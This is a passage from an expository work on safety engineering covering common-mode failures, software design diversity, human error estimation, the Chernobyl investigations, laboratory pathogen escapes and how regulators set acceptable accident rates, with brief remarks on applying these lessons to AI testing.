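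Construction workers on a neighbouring site had earlier cut a buried grounding cable, which weakened the building's electrical system. CDC did not routinely check the grounding, so the damage went unnoticed until lightning struck. CDC was right that nobody was at risk, because the laboratory was not yet fully in use and contained no live agents. But in its statement, CDC praised the "redundant safety systems" of its laboratories without mentioning that the backup power had failed.

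CDC's designers put the backup generators in a central plant that also served other buildings. According to GAO, some CDC engineers questioned this during the design and would have preferred simple generators close to the laboratory. CDC planned to add a connection to a second central plant, which would give the laboratory another source of power, but some engineers worried, as Perrow's theory would suggest, that such an integrated system would be more likely to fail.

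When rain from Hurricane Harvey flooded Arkema's chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, in August 2017, it defeated all four of the plant's layers of protection, more than the lightning did. The plant made organic peroxides, which decompose and catch fire if they get too warm, and kept some of them in seven refrigerated warehouses at temperatures as low as −29°C. *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), identifies the four layers in Arkema's own hazard analysis: duplicate refrigeration, emergency generators, cooling with liquid nitrogen, and refrigerated trailers.

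By the afternoon of Sunday 27 August, parts of the site were under 1.2 metres of water. Workers switched off one warehouse after another ahead of the flood and moved the peroxides into the trailers. At about 2 a.m. on Monday the water reached the main transformers. The generators started automatically, but workers had to turn them off for their own safety as the water rose. Then the forklifts and trucks began to fail. The crew moved the last containers, about 2,160 of them, by hand, and had to leave three of the nine loaded trailers on low ground.

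Those three trailers lost their refrigeration and burned. The six on higher ground had not caught fire when emergency crews deliberately burned them on 3 September, and CSB thinks their refrigeration was probably still working. As at Onagawa, the equipment that survived was only slightly higher than the equipment that didn't.

The storm also made it harder to keep people at a distance, which was the last protection. Officials evacuated everyone within 1.5 miles (2.4 kilometres), but flooding had closed parts of the main interstate highway, so they kept another road through the zone open for relief traffic. Police officers drove through the smoke on that road. In all, 21 people sought medical attention.

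### Choosing a design basis

Arkema's analysts had not recorded flooding as a hazard to the refrigerated warehouses. The plant had flooded before, but investigators found that long-serving employees could not recall water deeper than two feet (60 centimetres), so the company did not think a flood could reach its safety systems (The Texas Tribune, 2018).

Memory is a poor guide to rare floods. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, so a site has a 33% chance of seeing at least one in 40 years. At about two out of three sites, employees who have worked there for all 40 years will never have seen one. For a 500-year flood, that is true of more than nine in ten sites.

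The plant was older than any flood map of the area, and the earliest one the CSB found, from 1985, showed little risk. Better information came in 2007, when a new map put part of the site in the 100-year flood zone and the rest in the 500-year zone. Arkema's insurer pointed this out in a 2016 report, but apart from a former manager, the plant's staff seem not to have known. Federal rules required the company to collect safety information about its processes but did not specifically mention flood maps.

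Even designers with good records need to know about events rarer than any in the record. They may take the worst known event and add a margin, or fit a curve to past events and extend it. Suppose a river reaches 3 metres once in 100 years. If each extra metre makes a flood ten times rarer, the river will reach 5 metres once in 10,000 years, but if each makes it only three times rarer, the river will reach 5 metres once in 900 years. A 50-year record will probably contain no flood above 3 metres, so it can't reliably show which curve is right.

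Fukushima Daiichi was originally designed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height measured at a nearby port when a tsunami crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. Geologists later found sand that a much larger tsunami had left far inland on the same stretch of coast in 869. Such deposits extend the record by centuries, but they give only a rough idea of how high the water was, and an even rougher one of its height at a particular site.

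Climate change makes these methods less reliable because they assume that the odds of a disaster stay the same over time. If heavier rain adds 30 centimetres to every flood on the river where each extra metre is ten times rarer, floods of any given height become twice as frequent. A wall built for the 1,000-year flood then protects only against the 500-year flood. This problem is limited to hazards that depend on the weather or the sea. Warming does not cause more earthquakes like the one that struck Japan, but a higher sea level increases the height that every tsunami reaches.

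Rainfall figures for Houston have already changed by much more than that. In 2018 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration raised its estimate of the 100-year one-day rainfall there from about 33 to 46 centimetres. The old 100-year storm became roughly a 25-year storm. A plant designed for that storm has an 80% chance of facing one at least as large within 40 years, instead of 33%. The revision used decades of extra data, including Harvey, so it reflects a longer record as well as any change in the climate. The agency designed its next rainfall atlas, Atlas 15, to account explicitly for the climate trend.

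When the CSB released its findings on Arkema (CSB, 2018), its chair, Vanessa Allen Sutherland, warned that severe weather was becoming more likely and that companies had very little guidance on planning for it. The investigators thought the industry's guidance would probably have been too limited to help Arkema even if the company had assessed the flood risk.

Engineers can reduce their dependence on the estimate by asking what happens if an event slightly exceeds it. At Fukushima Daiichi, a wave just below the plant's ground level of 10 metres would have destroyed the shoreline pumps, but a slightly higher one could enter the basements and cut off most of the remaining power. Engineers call such a sudden jump in damage a cliff edge. They can find one from the plant's drawings, without knowing how often tsunamis happen, and then move equipment or seal doors to remove it.

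Another precaution is to keep spare equipment somewhere else. After 2011, American reactor owners bought portable pumps and generators, and stored more at two national depots. This equipment can help whatever caused the loss of power. But workers have to reach the plant and connect it in time, and the disaster itself may get in their way, as it did when it buried the inlet at Fukushima Daiichi.

### Mistakes that separate designers share

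Height and distance protect equipment from water and fire, but not from a mistaken assumption behind the whole design. The generators, batteries and sea wall at Fukushima Daiichi all depended on the same estimate of the tsunami. Engineers sometimes try to avoid shared mistakes by having a different team design each backup. In software, this is called N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the computer uses the output that most of the programs agree on. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and fail independently, at least two will fail on the same run about three times in a million.

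*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large test of that assumption. Students at two American universities worked separately from the same specification to write a program that decides from radar signals whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Earlier researchers had used the specification and helped to correct it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

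Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than chance would predict, and on some inputs eight failed. Given how rarely each program failed, the chance of seeing even one input cause eight failures in a million tests would have been less than one in a billion if the failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately tend to make mistakes in the same places.

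Supporters of the method objected that the programmers in the experiment were students, not professionals. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that some critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. The objection about students has some force because professionals might make fewer mistakes, but it gives no reason to think those mistakes would be independent.

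The choice of problem may matter more. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, points out that two programs can fail together even when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose a program raises an alarm if any one of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition affects the output only when all the other conditions are false, because otherwise the alarm sounds anyway. If the others are all false on a fraction s of inputs, and each program independently goes wrong on those inputs with probability e, then each program fails on a fraction es of all inputs and both fail on e²s. If the failures were independent, both would fail on only (es)². Joint failures are therefore 1/s times as common as independence would predict, or a hundred times as common if s is 1 in 100.

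The launch program contained many such combinations, and Bishop thinks it may have been close to a worst case. In another experiment, on reactor shutdown software, he and his colleagues found that some pairs of faults coincided far more often than chance predicted and others far less. Two programs will never both be wrong about a value at once if one errs only by giving 0 when the correct value is 1, and the other only by giving 1 when it is 0.

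Bishop's figures support the reply that diversity helps, though less than independence would predict. In an experiment for NASA, groups of three programs failed on average only four times less often than a single program. In a later flight-control experiment with a better specification and more thorough testing, they failed about 13 times less often, or 58 times if the voting system also corrected errors along the way. In several experiments, many of the shared faults came from gaps or ambiguities in the specification that separate teams resolved in the same wrong way. Improving the specification therefore made the programs more reliable and more independent.

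Diversity is also more useful where a system has a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway signals controlled by two programs, which turn red if the programs disagree. Such a pair is dangerous only when both programs make the same mistake, whereas a system of three voting programs can also fail when two outvote a correct one. The drawback is that trains sometimes stop unnecessarily. A reactor can usually shut down in the same way, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

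Cost was long the main obstacle to writing a program several times. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions cheap enough that people are starting to experiment with the method again. But if one model writes every version from one specification, the versions may well share its mistakes, and adding more would help about as little as the third pump. Different models or separate specifications might help, but anyone relying on the vote would first have to measure how often the programs fail together.

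## How far operator error can be predicted and prevented

Many dangerous facilities have a second person check the first person's work, but the two can make the same mistake even when they work separately. A worker might forget to reopen a valve 3 times in 1,000, and a checker might overlook a closed valve equally often. If their errors were independent, both would fail only 9 times in a million. The real rate can be higher, because the checker may trust a colleague who is usually right or misread the same faded label.

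### Putting numbers on human error

Human reliability analysis is the part of probabilistic risk assessment that estimates how often people make mistakes. Its best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) set out the method in a draft for the NRC, and the final version appeared in 1983.

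An analyst using THERP breaks a job into steps and gives each step a base error rate, often 3 in 1,000. The analyst then raises the rate for "performance shaping factors" such as stress, long hours, confusing labels and badly written instructions. Finally, the analyst arranges the steps in a tree, much like an event tree, and includes the chance that someone will notice an error and correct it.

The last adjustment is for dependence, the extent to which one failure makes the next more likely. Swain and Guttmann use five levels. If p is the checker's own error rate, the chance that the checker fails once the first worker has failed is (1 + 19p)/20 for low dependence, (1 + 6p)/7 for moderate and (1 + p)/2 for high. For the forgotten valve, p is 0.003:

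| Dependence | Chance that the checker also fails | Double failures per million jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003 | 9 |
| Low | 0.053 | 160 |
| Moderate | 0.145 | 440 |
| High | 0.50 | 1,500 |
| Complete | 1 | 3,000 |

Moderate dependence gives about 4 double failures in 10,000 jobs, nearly 50 times as many as independence would. At that level, halving the checker's own error rate cuts double failures by less than 1%, because nearly all of them come from causes the two people share. Reducing the dependence from moderate to low cuts them by almost two-thirds.

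Swain and Guttmann use a tax return to explain the levels of dependence between tasks. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice in the same direction will probably repeat any mistake, so dependence is high. Adding in the opposite direction the second time lowers it, and waiting a day makes the two sums almost independent. But someone who misunderstood an ambiguous instruction will probably misunderstand it again the next day. At a plant, dependence is greater when two tasks are close together in time and space, or when the two workers doing them have similar training and status.

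One person can also defeat several barriers. In an example that Swain and Guttmann take from the *Reactor Safety Study*, a technician adjusts three safety instruments with the same test equipment and has a 1 in 100 chance of setting up that equipment wrongly. The analysts judged that the technician would adjust the first instrument without suspicion, become suspicious nine times out of ten when the second also seemed wrong, and, if still not suspicious, adjust the third as well. All three instruments would therefore be wrong once in 1,000 times, compared with once in a million if the three mistakes were independent.

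The "nine times out of ten" figure and many others in the handbook were guesses by experienced people. Swain and Guttmann called their dependence levels interim values and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, have since objected that the levels don't consistently cover the range of possible dependence. In 2021 the NRC published a new model for assessing how a first failure changes the situation in which people take the next action.

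THERP also suits skipped steps much better than mistaken beliefs. An analyst can list the steps in a written procedure and estimate how often people skip each one, but the mistaken beliefs a crew might form are much harder to list. At Three Mile Island the whole crew shared a mistaken belief, so a second operator checking the decision to cut back the emergency cooling would probably have agreed with it.

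The method is more useful for finding tasks in which operators are likely to make mistakes. The final version of Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* gives this as its second purpose. An analyst who finds two identical switches side by side can recommend moving one without knowing whether operators confuse them once in 100 times or once in 1,000.

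### Active errors and latent conditions

Somebody may have put those switches side by side years before an operator confused them. The British psychologist James Reason built his theory of accidents on this delay. In *Human Error* (1990) and later work, he distinguished active errors from latent conditions. An active error is a mistake by someone in direct contact with the hazard, such as a pilot or a control room operator, and its effects appear almost at once. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers or maintenance staff leave behind. They include latent faults such as the cracks in Pirbright's drain, as well as understaffing, unworkable procedures and poor training.

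James Reason compared barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Managers can look for latent conditions, such as poor design or maintenance, before an accident, but they can't know which worker will make a slip on a given day.

Reason's theory of latent conditions is easier to apply after an accident than before one. Every large facility has old equipment and awkward procedures, most of which never contribute to a disaster. Reason himself later asked whether investigators were searching too widely for causes. A latent condition is a good explanation only if an investigator can show how it led to the error.

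The American sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how capable people can come to accept a latent condition they know about. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the seals whose erosion on earlier flights had worried Feynman. Each time engineers found damage, they analysed it, gave a reason for accepting that much and recorded the decision through the proper channels. They then judged the next flight against the new limit. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, engineers and managers reached most of these decisions together by following the rules, contrary to the common view that managers had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule.

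A run of successes makes this worse. *Challenger*'s last launch was the shuttle program's 25th. Even if each launch had a 1 in 25 chance of being fatal, NASA would have had a 38% chance of getting through the first 24 without a loss. The record was weak evidence that the seals were safe, but people who had watched every launch succeed could easily have found it convincing.

### The two verdicts on Chernobyl

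An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported twice on the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine, and blamed the operators much less the second time. Its first report, *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1986), usually called INSAG-1, relied on what Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna four months after the accident. In it, the group blamed "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", combined with certain features of the reactor.

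On 25 April 1986 the crew of unit 4 at Chernobyl was preparing to test whether a turbine, still spinning after its steam was cut off, could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The electricity grid's controller delayed the test, and the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours. When the crew reduced the power further, it fell to 30 megawatts of heat, about 1% of the maximum. The test required at least 700. They raised it to 200 only by withdrawing most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so restrain the chain reaction.

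Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so in this type of reactor more steam in the core meant a faster chain reaction, which boiled more water. Other effects outweighed this one in normal operation, but not at low power with most of the control rods out. The crew started the test at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April. The pumps slowed, more water boiled, and someone pressed the emergency shutdown button. Within seconds the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The accident killed 31 plant workers and emergency responders in the first months, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people.

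The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, describes a control rod defect that the Soviet experts had left out. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the chain reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before it slowed down. Full insertion took 18 seconds. Pressing the shutdown button may therefore have turned a dangerous rise in power into an explosion.

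Specialists had found this effect in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised to change the rods, but did not. Apparently many people thought the conditions that made the effect dangerous would never occur.

The second report also withdrew or weakened most of the charges against the crew:

| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
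|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| They switched off the emergency core cooling | The chief engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown itself might have destroyed the reactor |
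| They ran all eight coolant pumps | No document forbade this, though some flow rates were too high |
| They left too few control rods in the core | True, and more dangerous than the crew knew |

The last charge matters most. The crew seem to have thought that the minimum number of rods was meant to keep the power even across a very large core. They didn't know that having fewer rods in place strengthened the effect of steam. The computer that calculated the number of rods in place was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

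The IAEA group still called the crew's critical actions "most ill judged", mainly because they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping when they could not reach the planned power. In 1986, the Soviet side had faulted both the operators and the reactor's design. The chairman of its atomic energy committee spoke of "gross violations of operating regulations by the workers", according to Time's *Soviet Union Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, but Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* shows that the Soviet report also proposed more and longer control rods and better automatic shutdown.

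Some people think the second verdict still blames the operators too much. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test and went to prison for his part in the accident, argued in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995) that the verdict gave an inaccurate picture of what happened. For example, he denied that the high flow of coolant had made the water boil at the very bottom of the core. Dyatlov had an interest in blaming the reactor, but the Chornobyl plant's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, also attributes the accident to the reactor's shortcomings. The IAEA group admits that nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

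Operator error explains how the Chernobyl reactor got into a dangerous state, but not why it could get there so easily or why the shutdown button made matters worse. To judge how much an accident depended on its operators, it helps to imagine another crew with the same training and information. At Three Mile Island, another crew would probably have done much the same, because the training was misleading. At Chernobyl, a more cautious crew might have abandoned the test they were running, but they would have known no more about how the control rods could make a shutdown dangerous.

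It also matters which cause people can remove. Replacing the crew would have made little difference to the 14 other operating reactors of this type. After the accident, Soviet engineers added fixed absorbers to weaken the effect of steam, made the shutdown faster and displayed the rod margin in the control room. These changes also protect reactors from later crews' mistakes.

### How pathogens have escaped from laboratories

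Many laboratory accidents that look like operator error also happened because the worker did not know about a hazard. In the worst cases, people often handled live pathogens they thought were dead, or relied on a filter or disinfectant that was not working.

| Accident | What failed | People affected | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | Missing exhaust filter | At least 66 deaths from anthrax | Reportedly hours, but Russia did not admit it until 1992 |
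| Singapore, 2003 | Samples contaminated with SARS virus | 1 infected | About two weeks |
| Taiwan, 2003 | Protection during a clean-up | 1 infected | About two weeks |
| Beijing, 2004 | Probably inactivation of SARS virus | 9 infected, 1 of whom died | About four weeks after the first known patient fell ill |
| CDC, Atlanta, 2014 | Inactivation of anthrax | About 80 possibly exposed, none ill | One week |
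| Dugway, Utah, 2015 | Inactivation of anthrax | Live spores sent to nearly 200 laboratories, nobody ill | More than ten years |
| Lanzhou, China, 2019 | Expired disinfectant | More than 10,000 infected with brucellosis | About four months |

The best-known account of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak comes from Ken Alibek, a former senior official of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In his account, workers at a military plant removed a clogged filter from the exhaust of a machine that dried anthrax spores. One of them left a note, but the supervisor did not record the removal in the logbook, and the next shift started the machine without the filter. Alibek heard this story secondhand. The evidence that the plant released the spores is much stronger. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of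 the plant. They estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped. Soviet officials had blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

The SARS virus, which caused a deadly epidemic of pneumonia in 2003, infected laboratory workers in three incidents after the epidemic ended. In Singapore, a student working on West Nile virus did not know that the samples also contained SARS. In Taiwan, a scientist in a laboratory of the highest containment level cleaned up spilled waste without enough protection. In Beijing, staff probably handled the virus outside the high-containment area because they believed it was inactive. One of them infected her mother, who died, and a nurse. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* counts six infected workers in the three places, four of them in Beijing, though it dates them all to 2003.

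In 2014, CDC staff sent live anthrax to laboratories with less protection because they thought they had killed it. They had treated the bacteria with acid and seen no growth in a sample after 24 hours. A week later, someone happened to look at the sample again and found bacteria growing. The acid treatment might not kill spores, and 24 hours was too short a test.

The US Army's laboratory at Dugway used radiation instead. Its tests missed spores that survived for years, partly because each test used only a small part of the material. If a batch contains ten live spores and staff test a twentieth of it, they will find nothing 60% of the time. A private laboratory noticed live spores in 2015. By then the Army had been sending out such material for more than a decade, and about half of the batches still at Dugway contained live spores.

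A factory in Lanzhou made a vaccine against brucellosis, a disease people normally catch from livestock. For about a month in the summer of 2019, it treated its waste gas with expired disinfectant, and the wind carried live bacteria to a neighbouring research institute and beyond. Staff at the institute began to test positive in late November. As at Pirbright, the treatment seemed to contain the pathogen but left enough of it alive to cause an outbreak.

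### What laboratory statistics leave out

The survey behind that count of SARS infections covers reports from 2000 to 2021. It found 309 incidents, eight of them fatal, involving 51 pathogens, and attributed 69.3% of the incidents to procedural errors by laboratory staff. A count of incidents can treat Lanzhou the same as one infected technician. The share of procedural errors is also probably too high, because a worker who spills a culture knows what happened, while someone who breathes in bacteria from a leak may never find out how they were infected. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* notes that the cause of many infections remains unknown.

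Failure rates are even harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much work laboratories do. In the survey, 75% of the escapes involved pathogens from the second-highest risk group and only 6.6% involved the highest. Far less work is done with the most dangerous pathogens, so these figures don't show that it is safer. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counts 38 laboratories worldwide at the highest containment level in 2010 and 2011. There were thousands at the level below, including 1,362 in the United States in 2008, but there was no official world total.

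American laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases of dangerous agents between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which caused a death or spread to other people. In 2010, 10,639 people had approval to work with these agents. If the number was similar in the other years, there was roughly one infection per 6,800 worker-years. But approval doesn't show how often someone handled a pathogen, so a person who worked with one every day may have faced a much higher risk than the average.

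*Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infections, mostly in well-educated people with years of experience. This may be because experience makes people overconfident, or because experienced staff do most of the risky work.

Many laboratory infections are never catalogued. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds that no earlier catalogue is complete, partly because they rely on people reporting their own cases. *Zika Virus Infection During Research Vaccine Development* reviews infections reported from 2011 to 2020, but excludes cases from veterinary laboratories, cases with unclear descriptions and infections that only later blood tests revealed. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of causes, but they make the count a minimum.

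### Remedies and the errors they introduce

Checklists are cheap, and hospitals have tested them on a large scale. A 2009 study found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of surgical patients in eight hospitals around the world after they introduced a World Health Organization checklist. When 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, adopted similar checklists, deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a drop that could have been chance. The Ontario hospitals had less room to improve, and some staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. A checklist also can't correct a wrong procedure. If a CDC checklist had included the step "wait 24 hours for growth", staff would have made the same mistake more consistently.

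An interlock physically prevents a dangerous action, for example by keeping a machine off while its door is open. The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine, is unusually clear evidence for interlocks. An earlier model had hardware that cut off the beam if the settings were unsafe. The designers of the Therac-25 relied on software instead, and between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, at least three of them fatal. The earlier model had one of the same software mistakes, but there it only blew fuses. A similar interlock could prevent an AI test from starting while the test environment has a route to the internet, which would guard against the kind of setup error behind the 2026 breaches.

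People may bypass an interlock, especially if it often stops legitimate work. Chernobyl's operators could disable some protection by connecting wires to accessible terminals, and their procedures sometimes allowed this. After the accident, the authorities introduced a two-key system. By THERP's reasoning, the second key adds little if its holder is a subordinate standing beside the first keyholder, and more if its holder works elsewhere and has to be told the reasons.

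Automation removes some opportunities for error. After American regulators required airliners to carry automatic ground-proximity warnings in the 1970s, airworthy aircraft crashed into hillsides much less often in the United States. The IAEA group argued in 1986 that automatic systems handle complex situations more reliably than people, because designers have far more time to think than an operator in an emergency. It added that the system must show operators the state of the plant so that they can act if the automation fails.

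The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over the easy work and leaves people with the rare, difficult cases, for which they then get little practice. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The confused crew held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Automation also copies a designer's mistake into every machine. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, and two of these aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

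Blameless reporting lets people admit honest mistakes without punishment. In 2001 Denmark gave its air traffic controllers this protection, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. The increase shows how many incidents controllers had been afraid to report, though it doesn't show that flying became safer. A rise in reports may therefore be good news. In the 1990s the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson compared hospital wards and found that the better-led teams reported more medication errors, apparently because their members felt free to discuss them.

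Staff can't report a mistake they haven't noticed, and Dugway's staff hadn't noticed theirs because their own tests indicated that the spores were dead. American rules now require laboratories to validate their inactivation methods and test the results. A second person repeating Dugway's test would usually have missed the same spores, so the dependence model suggests giving the required test to a different laboratory, which should use a larger sample and wait longer for growth.

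## What failure rate is acceptable

Better checks make releases rarer, but no set of barriers makes them impossible, so somebody has to decide how often a facility may fail. In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that designers should reduce the probability of dangerous reactor accidents to "an acceptable minimum", according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The commission gave no figure, and nobody could yet calculate whether a reactor met one. Once Rasmussen's team had shown how to estimate the probability, regulators had to choose the highest probability they would accept.

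### Comparison with everyday risks

One way to choose an acceptable failure rate is to look at the risks people already take. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of activities such as driving and flying with estimates of their benefits. He reasoned that a society had in effect accepted any risk it had lived with for a long time.

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) sets out Starr's main findings. People seemed willing to accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose than from those imposed on them. They seemed to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. The acceptable risk seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity that was twice as useful could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

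Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to Starr's data and got different results. Doubling the benefit multiplied the acceptable risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and about 64 for involuntary ones, but the involuntary curve was fitted to only three activities. The two curves crossed, so there was no fixed ratio of 1,000 between them.

The estimates of benefit were just as fragile. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, based on how much national income might fall without it. Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100. If acceptable risk rose with the cube of the benefit, that tenfold difference would change the limit for power stations a thousandfold.

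They also doubted that past behaviour shows which risks people accept, because people often act on poor information. Starr had noticed that more people travelled by car as driving became safer. But incomes rose about fourfold over the same period, so perhaps more people could afford cars. Starr had attached caveats to his results, but others often left them out when they cited him.

Comparisons are more useful within a single industry. *The Development and Application of Quantitative Risk* lists deaths per 100 million hours of exposure, or about 1,000 working lives. The figure was 3.5 for the chemical industry, 40 for coal mining, 250 for aircrew and 7,000 for professional boxers. A chemical company can use such a list to check that a new plant is no more dangerous to its workers than existing plants, but not to judge the risk to people who live nearby.

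### Stricter limits for larger accidents

A containment failure can also kill many people at once. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, proposed that the acceptable frequency of a reactor accident should depend on its size, which he measured by the amount of radioactive iodine released. He drew a line on a graph of size against frequency, and accidents above the line were unacceptable. Small releases could happen fairly often, but large ones had to be very rare.

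If size is measured in deaths, a limit of this kind has the form:

highest acceptable frequency = C / Nᵃ

Here N is the number of deaths, C sets the overall strictness and a sets how quickly the limit tightens. When a is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so accidents of every size on the line have the same expected number of deaths per year. Farmer's line was steeper, with a at about 1.5. The table starts from a hypothetical limit of one accident with 10 deaths in 10,000 years:

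| Deaths | Limit if a = 1 | Limit if a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 320,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million years | 1 in 10 million years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million years | 1 in 320 million years |

Under the steeper line, one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. The number of dead is the same, but a single large accident can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a town. People can reasonably disagree about how much extra weight large accidents deserve.

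Regulators disagree about what failure rate is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) looks at limits in other industries before considering AI. It cites a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from once in a million years, under British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to once in 100 billion years, under Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. Some of the difference may come from how much activity each rule covers, but a factor of 100,000 suggests that the limits don't follow a common principle.

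### As low as reasonably practicable

British regulators use two limits. A nuclear plant may not expose a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year, and a risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable". In between, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The upper limit for workers, who choose the risk, is 1 in 1,000 a year. That is ten times the limit for the public, a far smaller allowance than Starr's factor of 1,000.

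Suppose a stronger tank would cut the chance of an accident with 100 deaths from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. Over 30 years it would prevent an expected 0.27 deaths. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £540,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a tank that cost £1 million. Under the British rule the company would probably have to buy it, because a cost of about twice the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. The company could refuse if the tank cost £50 million.

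Critics complain that the British rule is vague, encourages too much caution and discourages innovation. It is vague, since it doesn't fix a ratio of cost to benefit. But it requires companies to keep adopting cheap improvements as they become available, whereas a company that only has to meet a fixed number has no reason to improve after meeting it.

### The American nuclear safety goals

American nuclear regulators took more than a decade to settle on acceptable accident rates. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. They defined a serious accident as one that might expose someone to more than a specified dose of radiation. Three years later an advisory committee to the Commission's successor, the NRC, proposed the same frequency for a much worse kind of accident, one about as harmful as the crash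 of a mid-sized airliner.

After Three Mile Island, the committee drafted a fuller set of limits, partly by comparing nuclear power with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. It also gave large accidents more weight per death by raising the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so an accident with 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000.

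The NRC's final policy, in 1986, was simpler. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. If about 5 people in 10,000 die in accidents each year, the limit is one in 2 million a year. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

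These health limits are awkward for engineers, because they depend on where people live and which way the wind blows. The NRC therefore also uses targets for the plant itself:

| Event | Target |
|---|---|
| Severe damage to the core | Less than 1 in 10,000 reactor-years |
| Containment failure, once the core is damaged | Less than 1 in 10 |
| Large release of radioactive material | Less than 1 in 1 million reactor-years |

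The targets are not quite consistent. A plant that only just met the first two would have a release about once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the third allows. The NRC's staff spent years trying to define a "large" release. In 1993 they concluded that a limit of one in a million reactor-years would be far stricter than the health limits however they defined "large", and the commissioners let them stop. Industry analysts later introduced another measure, the frequency of large early releases, which they defined by how quickly the containment's contents could escape.

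The NRC uses its goals to judge whether its regulations are strict enough. It does not require each plant to meet them as a condition of its licence, because its commissioners thought the calculations were too uncertain. Where to set such a target is a separate question from whether anyone can show that a plant meets it.

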